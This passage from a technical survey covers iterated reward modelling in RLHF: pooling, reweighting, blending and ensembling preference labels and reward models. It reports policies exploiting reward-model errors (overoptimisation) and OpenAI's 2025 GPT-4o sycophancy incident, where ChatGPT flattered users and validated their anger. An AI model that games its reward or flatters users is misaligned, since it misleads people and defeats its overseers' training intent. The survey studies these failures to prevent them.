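| RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

In each round, the team mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those. They particularly wanted labels on high-scoring responses because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of such responses in the data. A policy trained for high scores produces more of them. Because RLHF also narrows the range of responses a policy writes, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

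Pooling labels can hide lower accuracy on the newest responses, which most resemble the current policy's. These are the hardest to tell apart, since both responses in a pair are usually good, and they make up only 19% of the pool. A test set with the same proportions would show an accuracy of about 71%, four points higher than on the newest responses alone. Anyone who pools labels should therefore test each round separately.

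Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with all three batches to those trained with the first two, but the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches, then trained a policy against each with identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the mixed-batch reward model.

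This is good evidence for collecting new labels but weaker evidence for keeping old ones. Replacing two-thirds of the first batch with newer comparisons helped, but no run used the newest batch alone, so we can't tell whether the remaining 15,000 old labels contributed anything. (Wolf and colleagues later compared pooling with other strategies directly.) The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, so the old and new labels may differ in reliability as well as in the responses they cover.

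Pooling helps most when people's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate, while shared errors do not. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, and that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. If most people in every round prefer responses with broken links, refitting on more of their labels makes the reward model more confident in that mistake.

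### Llama 2's labels and its lost rhymes

Meta followed a similar routine on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of labels that eventually totaled 1.4 million comparisons, and the team added 1.5 million more from public datasets. Meta's researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes, so they collected labels on the latest policy's responses before each new round of training.

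Meta also kept data that had little to do with the latest policy. It used public datasets as a stopgap while it collected its own labels. In principle, the reward model only needed to judge Llama 2's responses, but the team saw no harm from the public data and left it in. Meta suggests that this data might help the reward model generalise and make its weaknesses harder to exploit. The final helpfulness reward model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample drawn equally from its safety comparisons and the public data.

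Meta's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the winner, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The team used these ratings to add a margin m to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

A strong preference gets a large margin m, so the winner must lead by more before the loss becomes small. Keeping the original judgement also lets a later reward model use details, such as preference strength, that an earlier one ignored. The ratings also show that some labels are stronger evidence than others. The helpfulness reward model agreed with 80.7% of held-out helpfulness labels marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those in the weakest category.

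*Llama 2* also reports a regression that appears to support pooling. The team trained the first few versions of the policy by rejection sampling, in which the policy generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the policy on the best one. Up to the third version, the team used only answers from the previous version. The third version improved overall but got worse at some things, such as rhyming in poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

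The restriction applied to the answers that the policy imitated, not to the labels used to train the reward model, so the regression is direct evidence for keeping old responses but only suggestive evidence for keeping old labels. A reward model could plausibly fail in a similar way. If the latest week's labels include no poems, a reward model trained only on that week is unlikely to learn to score rhymes well. This fits the earlier finding by Aouad and colleagues that the number of labels matters less than one might expect, which makes coverage the better reason to keep old labels. Meta's fix also brings back the problem of stale scores, because finding the best old answers requires a score for each, and a developer who copies the method has to decide which reward model should provide it.

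### DeepSeekMath's 10%

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes an alternative to retraining on every label, which is to continue training the existing reward model instead of starting a new one. After each round, the current policy's answers become new training data for the reward model, mixed with some older data through "a replay mechanism that incorporates 10% of historical data".

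That phrase could mean that they add a tenth of the old data to the new, or that old data makes up a tenth of the mixture. The difference matters. Take a store of 3,000 old comparisons and 1,000 new ones, then a later stage with 30,000 old ones and another 1,000 new:

| | New share with 3,000 old comparisons | New share with 30,000 old comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Use the full pool | 25% | 3% |
| Add a tenth of the old data | 77% | 25% |
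| Make old data a tenth of the mixture | 90% | 90% |

With 3,000 old comparisons, adding a tenth of them means using 300, while a mixture that is one-tenth old needs only 111. As the store grows, old data gradually dominates again if a fixed fraction of it is added, but not if its share of the mixture is fixed. The wording slightly favours adding a tenth of the old data, since the 10% is "of historical data", but neither the description nor the published algorithm specifies which is meant.

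These shares understate the influence of old data in DeepSeekMath. The reward model starts each round with parameters learned from earlier data, so replay only has to stop it from forgetting. A reward model trained afresh, as at Anthropic, learns only from the labels in the current mixture, so limiting old data to the same 10% would be a much more drastic cut.

Shao and colleagues ran two rounds and reported a significant improvement in mathematical accuracy, mostly in the first. They did not compare different amounts of replay, so the result does not show that 10% is a good choice. Their labels also come from a rule that checks whether an answer is correct. Such labels cost little to produce and cannot become outdated when tastes change, so they avoid two of the main difficulties with human labels.

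### Weighting stored labels towards the current policy

Both approaches need new labels, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes repeated rounds of human labelling as effective but expensive and slow. Ackermann and colleagues adapt the reward model without new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, mentioned earlier, keeps all the labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the old one was.

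The weight follows from writing out how a stored comparison arises. Someone draws a prompt x, the old policy writes two responses, and a person prefers y_c to y_r:

$$P_{\text{old}}(x,y_c,y_r) = P(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)\;P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

The developer wants a low average loss on comparisons from the current policy, P_now, but has samples only from P_old. Multiplying and dividing by P_old turns one average into the other:

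$$\sum P_{\text{now}}\,L = \sum P_{\text{old}}\,\frac{P_{\text{now}}}{P_{\text{old}}}\,L$$

So each stored loss needs the weight P_now/P_old. The prompts are the same in both cases, so P(x) cancels. People would make the same choice between the same two responses whoever wrote them, so P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) cancels too, which leaves

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

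If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, then w = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the comparison counts one and a half times as much as before. Swapping the two ratios would give the same weight, so the weight measures how relevant a pair is regardless of which response won. If both responses had become half as likely, the weight would be 0.25.

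The second cancellation holds only if preferences have not changed since the person gave the label. If they have, the correct weight also includes the ratio of the current preference probability to the old one, which cannot be computed from any policy. The method therefore corrects only for changes in the policy.

In practice, retraining the reward model after every policy update would take far too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

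1. Train a reward model on the stored labels, all with weight 1, and train the policy against it on 100,000 samples.
2. Compute each stored pair's weight from the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same labels with these weights.
3. Make the current policy the new reference point for the KL penalty, since the reward model should now be most accurate near it. Reset the value function and the optimiser, which still reflect the old reward model.
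4. Train the policy on another 100,000 samples, and repeat from step 2.

Resetting the value function removes the leftover estimates that PEBBLE has to correct through further training, but the new value function is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. The method worked better with long stages than with short ones.

### Results on summaries and chat

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. It labelled 278,496 pairs of responses from the starting policy and later judged how often each trained policy's response beat a reference response. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The models came from the open Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

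| Task and model size | Starting policy | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9 billion | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1 billion | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
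| Chat, Qwen 1.5 billion | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and between two and four points on chat. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points for the trained policies. The other rows each come from a single run, so the chat results could be partly due to chance. A separate test replaced the gold reward model with the language model GPT-4.1 nano, which both labeled the training pairs and judged the results. In that test, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with ordinary RLHF to 70.4% with three stages.

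On the 1-billion-parameter model, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary RLHF. The increase is modest because generating responses takes far longer than retraining a reward model. Adding more stages continued to improve the win rate, but by smaller amounts. In a single run, it rose from 71.7% with three stages to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five.

### The variance objection

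The standard objection to importance weights is that they become extreme for long texts, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy is 2% more likely to write each token, the ratio over 200 tokens is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2% less likely, the ratio is about 0.018. These ratios differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though each token's probability changed by only 2%.

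A few comparisons then largely determine the fit. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 stored comparisons have a weight of 52 and the rest have 0.018. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the store is about as informative as 11 equally weighted labels. One mistaken label among those ten would seriously distort the fit. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to the largest weight, W. Since the bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, keeping it constant takes about W² times as many labels.

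Ackermann and colleagues respond by raising the weights to a small power η, which flattens them. This adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. With η = 1 the weights stay the same, and with η = 0 they all become 1. The paper uses η = 0.001, which turns 52 into 1.004, 0.018 into 0.996, and the 1.5 from the earlier example into 1.0004. They also replace the old policy's probability in the denominator with a blend of 90% old and 10% current, which caps every weight at 10 before flattening and at 1.0023 afterwards.

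This solves the variance problem, but the weights may no longer do anything. A comparison would have to become e⁵⁰ times less likely before its influence fell by about 5%. With weights so close to 1, the retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as the first.

An ablation on the summary task, with one run per condition, suggests where most of the gain comes from:

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
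| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| With the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| With a new reference point for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. Retraining the reward model adds between 1.1 and 4.2 points, depending on the version compared, and even that gain may not come from the weights. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models trained twice with the same configuration disagree on a substantial share of pairs, and a policy that has learned to exploit one model's particular errors may lose its advantage under another. The ablation does not include a run that retrains the reward model with every weight set to 1, which would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining.

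Tests of other exponents were inconclusive. Win rates were 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. All four beat the 64.4% for ordinary RLHF, but the lack of any trend suggests that random variation between runs is about as large as the effect of the exponent. Ackermann and colleagues recommend a setting close to the geometric mean of the token ratios, which would turn the ratio of 52 back into 1.02. For their chatbot responses of 106 tokens, that implies an exponent of about 0.009, so 0.01 matches their advice better than the 0.001 they used.

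The ablation is also relevant to DeepSeekMath, which likewise made the current policy the new reference point in each round. Some of its reported improvement may therefore come from that change rather than from the updated reward model.

Even if the weights work as intended, they can only shift emphasis among responses already in the store. If the old policy wrote a certain kind of response once in a million times, the 278,496 stored pairs contain about half an example of it on average. If the current policy now writes such responses constantly, no weight can make up for the missing labels. Labelling the newest policy's responses, as Anthropic and Meta do, addresses this.

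The weights also require the old policy's probability for every stored response. This is easy to compute when one known policy generated all the responses. If the pool spans many rounds, the developer must either keep every policy or record each response's probability at generation. Much of the public data in Llama 2's mixture, such as answers that people posted on Stack Exchange, has no such probability.

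### Adapting a reward model with unlabelled responses

Two other methods keep the old labels and learn from new responses that nobody has labelled. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, retrain the reward model on samples from the current policy. The first method uses the samples only to improve the reward model's internal representation of text. The second method creates artificial preferences and adds them to the human ones. It generates several answers to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If one group is large enough, it labels an answer from that group as better than an answer from outside it.

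This method treats the policy's most common answer as its best. That may be reasonable for factual questions, where correct answers agree and errors vary. It is riskier for an overoptimised policy. For example, if the policy has learned to open most answers with praise for the user, the method could label those answers as preferred and strengthen the habit.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the version with artificial preferences, and it beat ordinary RLHF in only one of four settings. On summaries, it scored 57.1% with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF, and 72.8% with Qwen, compared with 80.5%. On chat, it scored 23.6% with Pythia, compared with 21.3% for ordinary RLHF, and 60.8% with Qwen, compared with 66.1%. They found no public code and wrote their own implementation, so the original might do better.

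In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) adapt a reward model to a new domain without creating new labels. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from one domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from another, such as Korean. One part of the network learns to predict the English preferences. A second part, the critic, learns to identify a text's domain from the model's internal representation, while the rest of the model learns to make the two domains indistinguishable. If this succeeds, whatever predicts preferences in English should also predict them in Korean.

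They prove a bound that explains the design:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{labelled}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar responses. Training reduces both terms on the right. Like pooling, the bound assumes a single standard of quality throughout.

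DIAL raised average accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661 when transferring from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 0.671 to 0.703 when transferring from polished to informal writing. With ten labelled examples and a large unlabelled set, it raised accuracy on a safety dataset from 0.845 to 0.920. When a reward model trained on short arguments rated long essays, DIAL beat the simpler alternatives on one measure of correlation but not on another.

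Wu and Choudhury did not test DIAL on successive policies, but its set-up would apply, with an earlier policy's labelled responses as one domain and the current policy's unlabelled responses as the other. The main risk comes from making the two domains indistinguishable. If the current policy differs from the old one mostly in how much it flatters the user, training would push the reward model to ignore flattery. That would help if the reward model had been overrating flattery, but it would do harm if the reward model needed to penalise flattery because people dislike it. Without labels on the new responses, the developer cannot tell which is the case.

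## The case for blending old and new reward models

Blending trains the policy on a combination of the old and new reward models' scores, whereas pooling keeps the old labels but discards the old model. The argument for blending is that the two versions make different mistakes. If the new version overrates some kind of response and the old one does not, the policy gains less by producing it than it would under the new version alone. The combined reward also changes less at each retraining, which helps algorithms like SAC, whose value estimates lag behind the reward.

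How much averaging helps depends on how far the versions' errors overlap. Suppose that each of k versions has errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is then

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the errors of four reward model versions are uncorrelated, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single version's. If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.8, the variance only falls to 85%, and averaging more versions can't bring it below 80%. Successive reward models trained on a growing pool of labels share most of their data, so their errors are probably substantially correlated.

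### Ways to combine versions

The simplest blend is a weighted average of scores, where λ is the weight on the new version:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde r_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\tilde r_{\text{new}}$$

The tildes mean that the system has first put both sets of scores on a common footing. A more cautious blend takes the lowest score that any version gives:

$$R = \min_k \tilde r_k$$

Under this rule, the policy gains nothing from a response that one version overrates, as long as another version rates it correctly. A compromise is to average the versions' scores and subtract a penalty proportional to their variance.

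A developer can also average the models' parameters φ instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{new}}$$

Averaging the versions' parameters produces a single network, which scores a response in one pass however many versions went into it. Its scores are close to the average of the versions' scores only if their parameters are similar. Suppose two reward models both compute twice a response's accuracy minus its length, but one measures length in its first internal unit and accuracy in its second, and the other does the reverse. After averaging, each unit computes half the length plus half the accuracy and has an output weight of 0.5. The merged model's score is therefore half the accuracy plus half the length, so it rewards length, which both originals penalised. Models that start from the same parameters are less likely to have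 this problem, so a reward model that continues training from its predecessor, as DeepSeekMath's does, is a better candidate for averaging than one with a different starting point.

### Centring and scaling

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so blending raw scores can give a meaningless result. In the running example, version 1 gives A, B and C lower scores than version 2 does, so the minimum of the raw scores is always version 1's score. Subtracting each version's average score for the prompt fixes this. A weighted average is less sensitive to the zero point because the offsets cancel when responses are compared, but only if both versions have scored every response.

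If one version's scores spread three times as widely as the other's, equal weights give it three times the influence. Dividing each version's centred scores by their standard deviation over many prompts equalises the two versions' influence, but a wide spread may reflect justified confidence, which the division would remove. Another option is to fit one multiplier per version on the same held-out human labels, so that under both versions a one-point lead means a 0.73 probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

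Centring alone gives these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, centred | 0.83 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Version 2, centred | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| Equal average | 0.47 | 0.37 | −0.83 |
| Equal average minus half the variance | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | −0.17 | −1.00 |

All three blends keep A ahead of B, as version 1 does. For the weighted average, the gap between A and B is

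$$(1-\lambda)(1.0) + \lambda(-0.8) = 1 - 1.8\lambda$$

so B overtakes A once λ exceeds about 0.56. If the system also divides each version's scores by their standard deviation on these three responses, the crossover moves to 0.61. A developer who sets λ to 0.6 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about A and B depending on the scaling.

The result of taking the minimum also depends on which responses the system used for centring. A leads B by 0.27 with all three in the sample, but by only 0.10 when the sample is just A and B. Under a weighted average, the gap is the same in both cases.

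### Running averages

A system that retrains often can fold each new version into a running average:

$$\bar\phi_k = (1-\lambda)\,\bar\phi_{k-1} + \lambda\,\phi_k$$

The same rule works for scores. With λ = 0.3, the original version keeps 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the weight after four updates. The four later versions have 10%, 15%, 21% and 30%, so the original, which was probably trained on the fewest labels, still counts for more than any version except the newest. Its share falls below 5% only after nine updates. Using a larger λ for the first few updates would reduce the original's share sooner.

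A running average of scores for a stored response needs only its previous blended score and one call to the new reward model. A new response has no previous score, so the system must either keep the old models and run them all, or average the models' parameters.

### Ensembles as a precedent

Most of the evidence for combining reward models comes from ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same job at the same time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on identical data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final scoring layer. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels for 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

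They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, for n up to 12,500. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. If one of five models overrates a response by ten points, the average rises by two, and a policy can exploit that.

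The second test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The two cautious blends reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (0.01). A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This supports the idea that policies drift towards responses on which the models disagree. Four or five models were enough for most of the benefit.

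An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, but its members can share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three separate scoring layers and finds that it reaches about the same gold score as three full models. *WARM* (2024), by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, averages the members' parameters into a single reward model.

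Members of these ensembles learn from the same or similar data, so none is obviously better than the others. Successive versions of a reward model differ in age, number of labels and the policy whose responses they judged. These differences may make their errors more varied, which helps a blend, but they also mean that the oldest version is often the worst. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout policy training and left open whether ensembles bring similar gains when developers retrain the reward models. Wolf and colleagues later tested blends across training rounds.

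### CREAM: using disagreement to soften labels

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measures how often the previous scorer agrees with the current one and trains the policy less confidently when agreement is low. It does not add the previous scorer's scores to the reward.

They work with self-rewarding language models, in which one model writes responses and also judges them. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A policy trained this way has an implicit score for each response:

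$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π_ref is a reference model and β is a constant. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect their ranking, and CREAM drops it. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt and ranks them by its implicit score.
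2. The previous round's model ranks the same five responses.
3. The algorithm computes Kendall's τ for each prompt. This is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.
4. It converts τ into a consistency rate, C = (τ + 1)/2, which is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and averages C over all prompts.
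5. The current model's favourite response y⁺ and least favourite y⁻ form a training pair, with the loss

$$L = -C \log P - (1-C)\log(1-P), \qquad P = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by C, and the second is the loss for the reversed label multiplied by 1 − C. The total is lowest when P equals C. With C = 1, a larger lead always lowers the loss. With C = 0.9, the loss is lowest at a lead of 2.2 points, and with C = 0.5, at a lead of zero.

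In the running example, version 1 ranks the responses A, B, C and version 2 ranks them B, A, C. They agree on two of the three pairs, so τ is 1/3 and C is 0.67. The training pair is B over C. Both versions prefer B, but their disagreement about A and B softens the label, so the target lead is only 0.69 points. Averaging C over all prompts also means that disagreement on one prompt softens the labels on every other. The method therefore adjusts to the overall level of disagreement and cannot single out the doubtful pairs, although its stated purpose was to learn less from them.

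Wang and colleagues started from two models of about 7 billion parameters each and measured average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. Before preference training, Llama-3 scored 80.24% and Llama-2 scored 49.35%.

| | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
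| Fixed C, chosen by search | 80.89% | 81.29% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| External reward model | 83.09% | 82.12% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

The main benefit is stability. After five rounds, Llama-3 had fallen to 68.59% with ordinary self-rewarding but was still at 82.73% with CREAM, close to its third-round peak of 83.65%. On Llama-2, using a fixed C instead of measuring agreement prevents most of the collapse, so softening the labels at all seems to matter more there than measuring agreement. On Llama-3, measuring agreement adds about two points in the second round. In that round, CREAM also beat blends of three models trained at different learning rates, which reached 81.34% with the average and 80.98% with the minimum.

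The first round is harder to interpret. Its average C is 0.39 in one set of results, but another set shows agreement of 0.73 between the first two CREAM models. If training used 0.39, the loss slightly favoured the reversed label. The derivation does not justify this, because it starts from a penalty on overconfidence that can lower C only to 0.5. The low figure may be an artefact of the first comparison, in which the previous model is the reference model itself. That model's implicit score is zero for every response, so the algorithm ranks responses by its plain log-probability instead. The current model's score subtracts the same log-probability, which tends to make the two rankings disagree.

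### Filtering pairs and replaying old ones

A stricter use of disagreement is to discard the disputed pairs. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare two scorers inside one model. One is the implicit DPO score, and the other is the model's answer when a prompt asks it which response is better. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the two disagreed on about 50% of pairs, as often as coin tosses would. The loss applies DPO only where they agree:

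$$L = \mathbb{1}[\text{scorers agree}]\; L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The second term trains the scorers to give similar and confident predictions, and α sets its strength.

Both scores come from the current model, but on pairs from the previous round, the implicit score mostly reproduces the previous model's labels. When the two scores disagree on those pairs, the conflict is largely between the previous model's judgments and the current model's.

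Filtering works when the two scorers' errors are independent. If each scorer is right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and accuracy stays at 70%. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on pairs where the scorers agreed. After three rounds with Mistral-7B, their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.92% against GPT-4 Turbo on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 10.74% for ordinary self-rewarding and 15.91% for an external reward model.

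Removing the component that refreshes and filters the labels lowered the final result to 22.43%, and removing the consistency term lowered it to 22.69%. So in the last round, most of the gain over earlier methods does not depend on either component alone. The two components also partly work against each other, because training scorers to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. A filter that keeps only pairs on which the versions agree would also discard the pair A and B, where the new version might have corrected the old one.

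Earlier judgements can also enter a blend through the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start from a DPO-trained model, use its implicit score to label new pairs, and mix these with preference data from before the bootstrapping began:

$$p_{\text{train}} = (1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{new}} + \gamma\,p_{\text{earlier}}$$

An equal mixture (γ = 0.5) worked best. Over two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.20% to 27.55% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model.

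Replay made little difference in the first round with Zephyr, where the win rate was 18.88% with new pairs alone and 19.03% with the equal mixture. A penalty on long responses had a much larger effect. Without it, the winners under the implicit score were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, and the win rate was 13.32% with new pairs alone and 15.92% with replay. Replay therefore added 2.6 points when the new labels had a strong bias towards length, and almost nothing once the penalty had removed that bias. This fits the case for blending, that old evidence helps most when the new scorer has a fault the old evidence lacks.

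Too much old data hurt Zephyr, whose win rate fell to 4.96% after two rounds of training on the earlier pairs alone, although Llama-3 improved slightly with the same training. Chen and colleagues also saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds, so replay did not remove the limits of a model that labels its own data.

### How a new signal can weaken an old one

Adding a new part to any weighted blend reduces the influence of the existing parts. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI's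 early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept the flattery under control.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and user ratings score it 1 point above. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.) If w is the weight on user ratings, the flattering answer's overall lead is

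$$(1-w)(-0.5) + w(1.0) = -0.5 + 1.5w$$

A flattering response scores lower than the alternative until w, the weight on what users like, reaches one third. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight towards what users like would be safe separately, but together they would make the flattering response score higher.

OpenAI's standard tests did not detect the problem, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the new model, and only some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began returning to the previous model on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

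These signals measured different things, so they were not successive versions of one reward model. OpenAI's account also does not isolate the effect of the user ratings. But the case is relevant to blending because the older signal was preventing a fault that no test measured. A developer who lowers the weight on an old reward model may lose similar protection without noticing. One way to look for this loss would be to compare the old and blended scores on the new policy's responses and read the responses where the scores differ most.

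### Whether old errors survive

The main objection to blending is that it preserves the old scorer's errors along with its useful judgements. Under a weighted average, a fraction 1 − λ of each old error remains. Suppose version 2 is right to prefer B to A, and every later version agrees. A running average with λ = 0.3 still puts A ahead by 0.46 after the first update and by 0.08 after the second, and puts B ahead only after the third. With weekly retraining, the policy would train on the wrong preference for two weeks.

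Taking the minimum score lets one accurate newer version correct a response that an old version overrates, but if the old version underrates a response, the low score stands for as long as that version remains in the blend. Underrating is a particular risk when the policy improves, because the policy may produce good responses of a kind absent from the old version's training data.

CREAM provides some evidence on how much the quality of the old scorer matters. For the first round's consistency check, Wang and colleagues replaced the previous model with a strong external reward model. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.2% for Llama-2 but barely changed for Llama-3, going from 81.7% to 81.6%. A weak old scorer seems to have limited the weaker model, Llama-2, but one round with two models is too little evidence to be sure.

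The two versions can also agree on a wrong ranking. In CREAM's second round, the rankings agreed on 92% of pairs, but Wang and colleagues report ranking accuracy of at most 70% on their test sets. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the current model would be wrong on at least 30% of them, and the two models would disagree on only 8%. Both models would therefore be wrong on at least 22%, and CREAM would barely soften those labels because C is high.

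Whether an old version deserves any weight depends on how accurate it is and how far its errors overlap with the new one's. Let s_old and s_new be the typical sizes of their errors and ρ the correlation between them. Minimising the variance of the blended error gives the old version a positive weight only if

$$\rho < \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the old version's error variance is twice the new one's. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best blend gives the old version a third of the weight and has a third less error variance than the new version alone. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the old version's best weight is 18% and the reduction is only about 5%. Above ρ = 0.71, giving the old version any positive weight increases the error variance. Pooling labels tends to make the new version both more accurate and more similar to the old one, and both changes weaken the case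 for blending. The calculation covers only average error, and a blend might still reduce how much a policy can gain by finding overrated responses.

A developer can estimate λ by collecting fresh labels on the current policy's responses and choosing the value that makes those labels most probable. If people split evenly between A and B, the best-fitting reward gap is zero and λ is 0.56. If seven out of ten prefer B, the gap is −0.85 and λ is slightly above 1, which leaves no positive weight for version 1. One pair is far too little evidence, but a few hundred could show whether version 1 still improves predictions. A fitted λ close to 1 is a reason to drop version 1, whether it was wrong from the start or people have since changed their minds.

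## The case for discounting old labels because preferences change

If a developer drops an outdated reward model but trains the next one on every stored label, the old model's influence remains. Pooling old and new labels works when they all reflect the same preferences. If people have changed, or the developer has rewritten the labelling instructions, an old label accurately records a preference that nobody holds any more, and pooling treats that preference as current.

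Suppose 900 people compared a detailed answer with a brief one, and 70% chose the detailed one. Tastes then change, and only 30 of the next 100 people choose it. The pooled labels favour the detailed answer by 660 to 340, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives it a lead of 0.66 points. Fitted to the newest labels alone, the model puts it 0.85 points behind. If 30% of people continued to choose the detailed answer, its pooled lead would disappear only after 900 people had judged the pair since the change.

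Lambert states that human preferences drift constantly. Whether old labels do more harm than good depends on how fast preferences drift and in which kinds of judgement.

### A reward that depends on time

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give the reward a date. The chance that someone at time t prefers one response to another becomes

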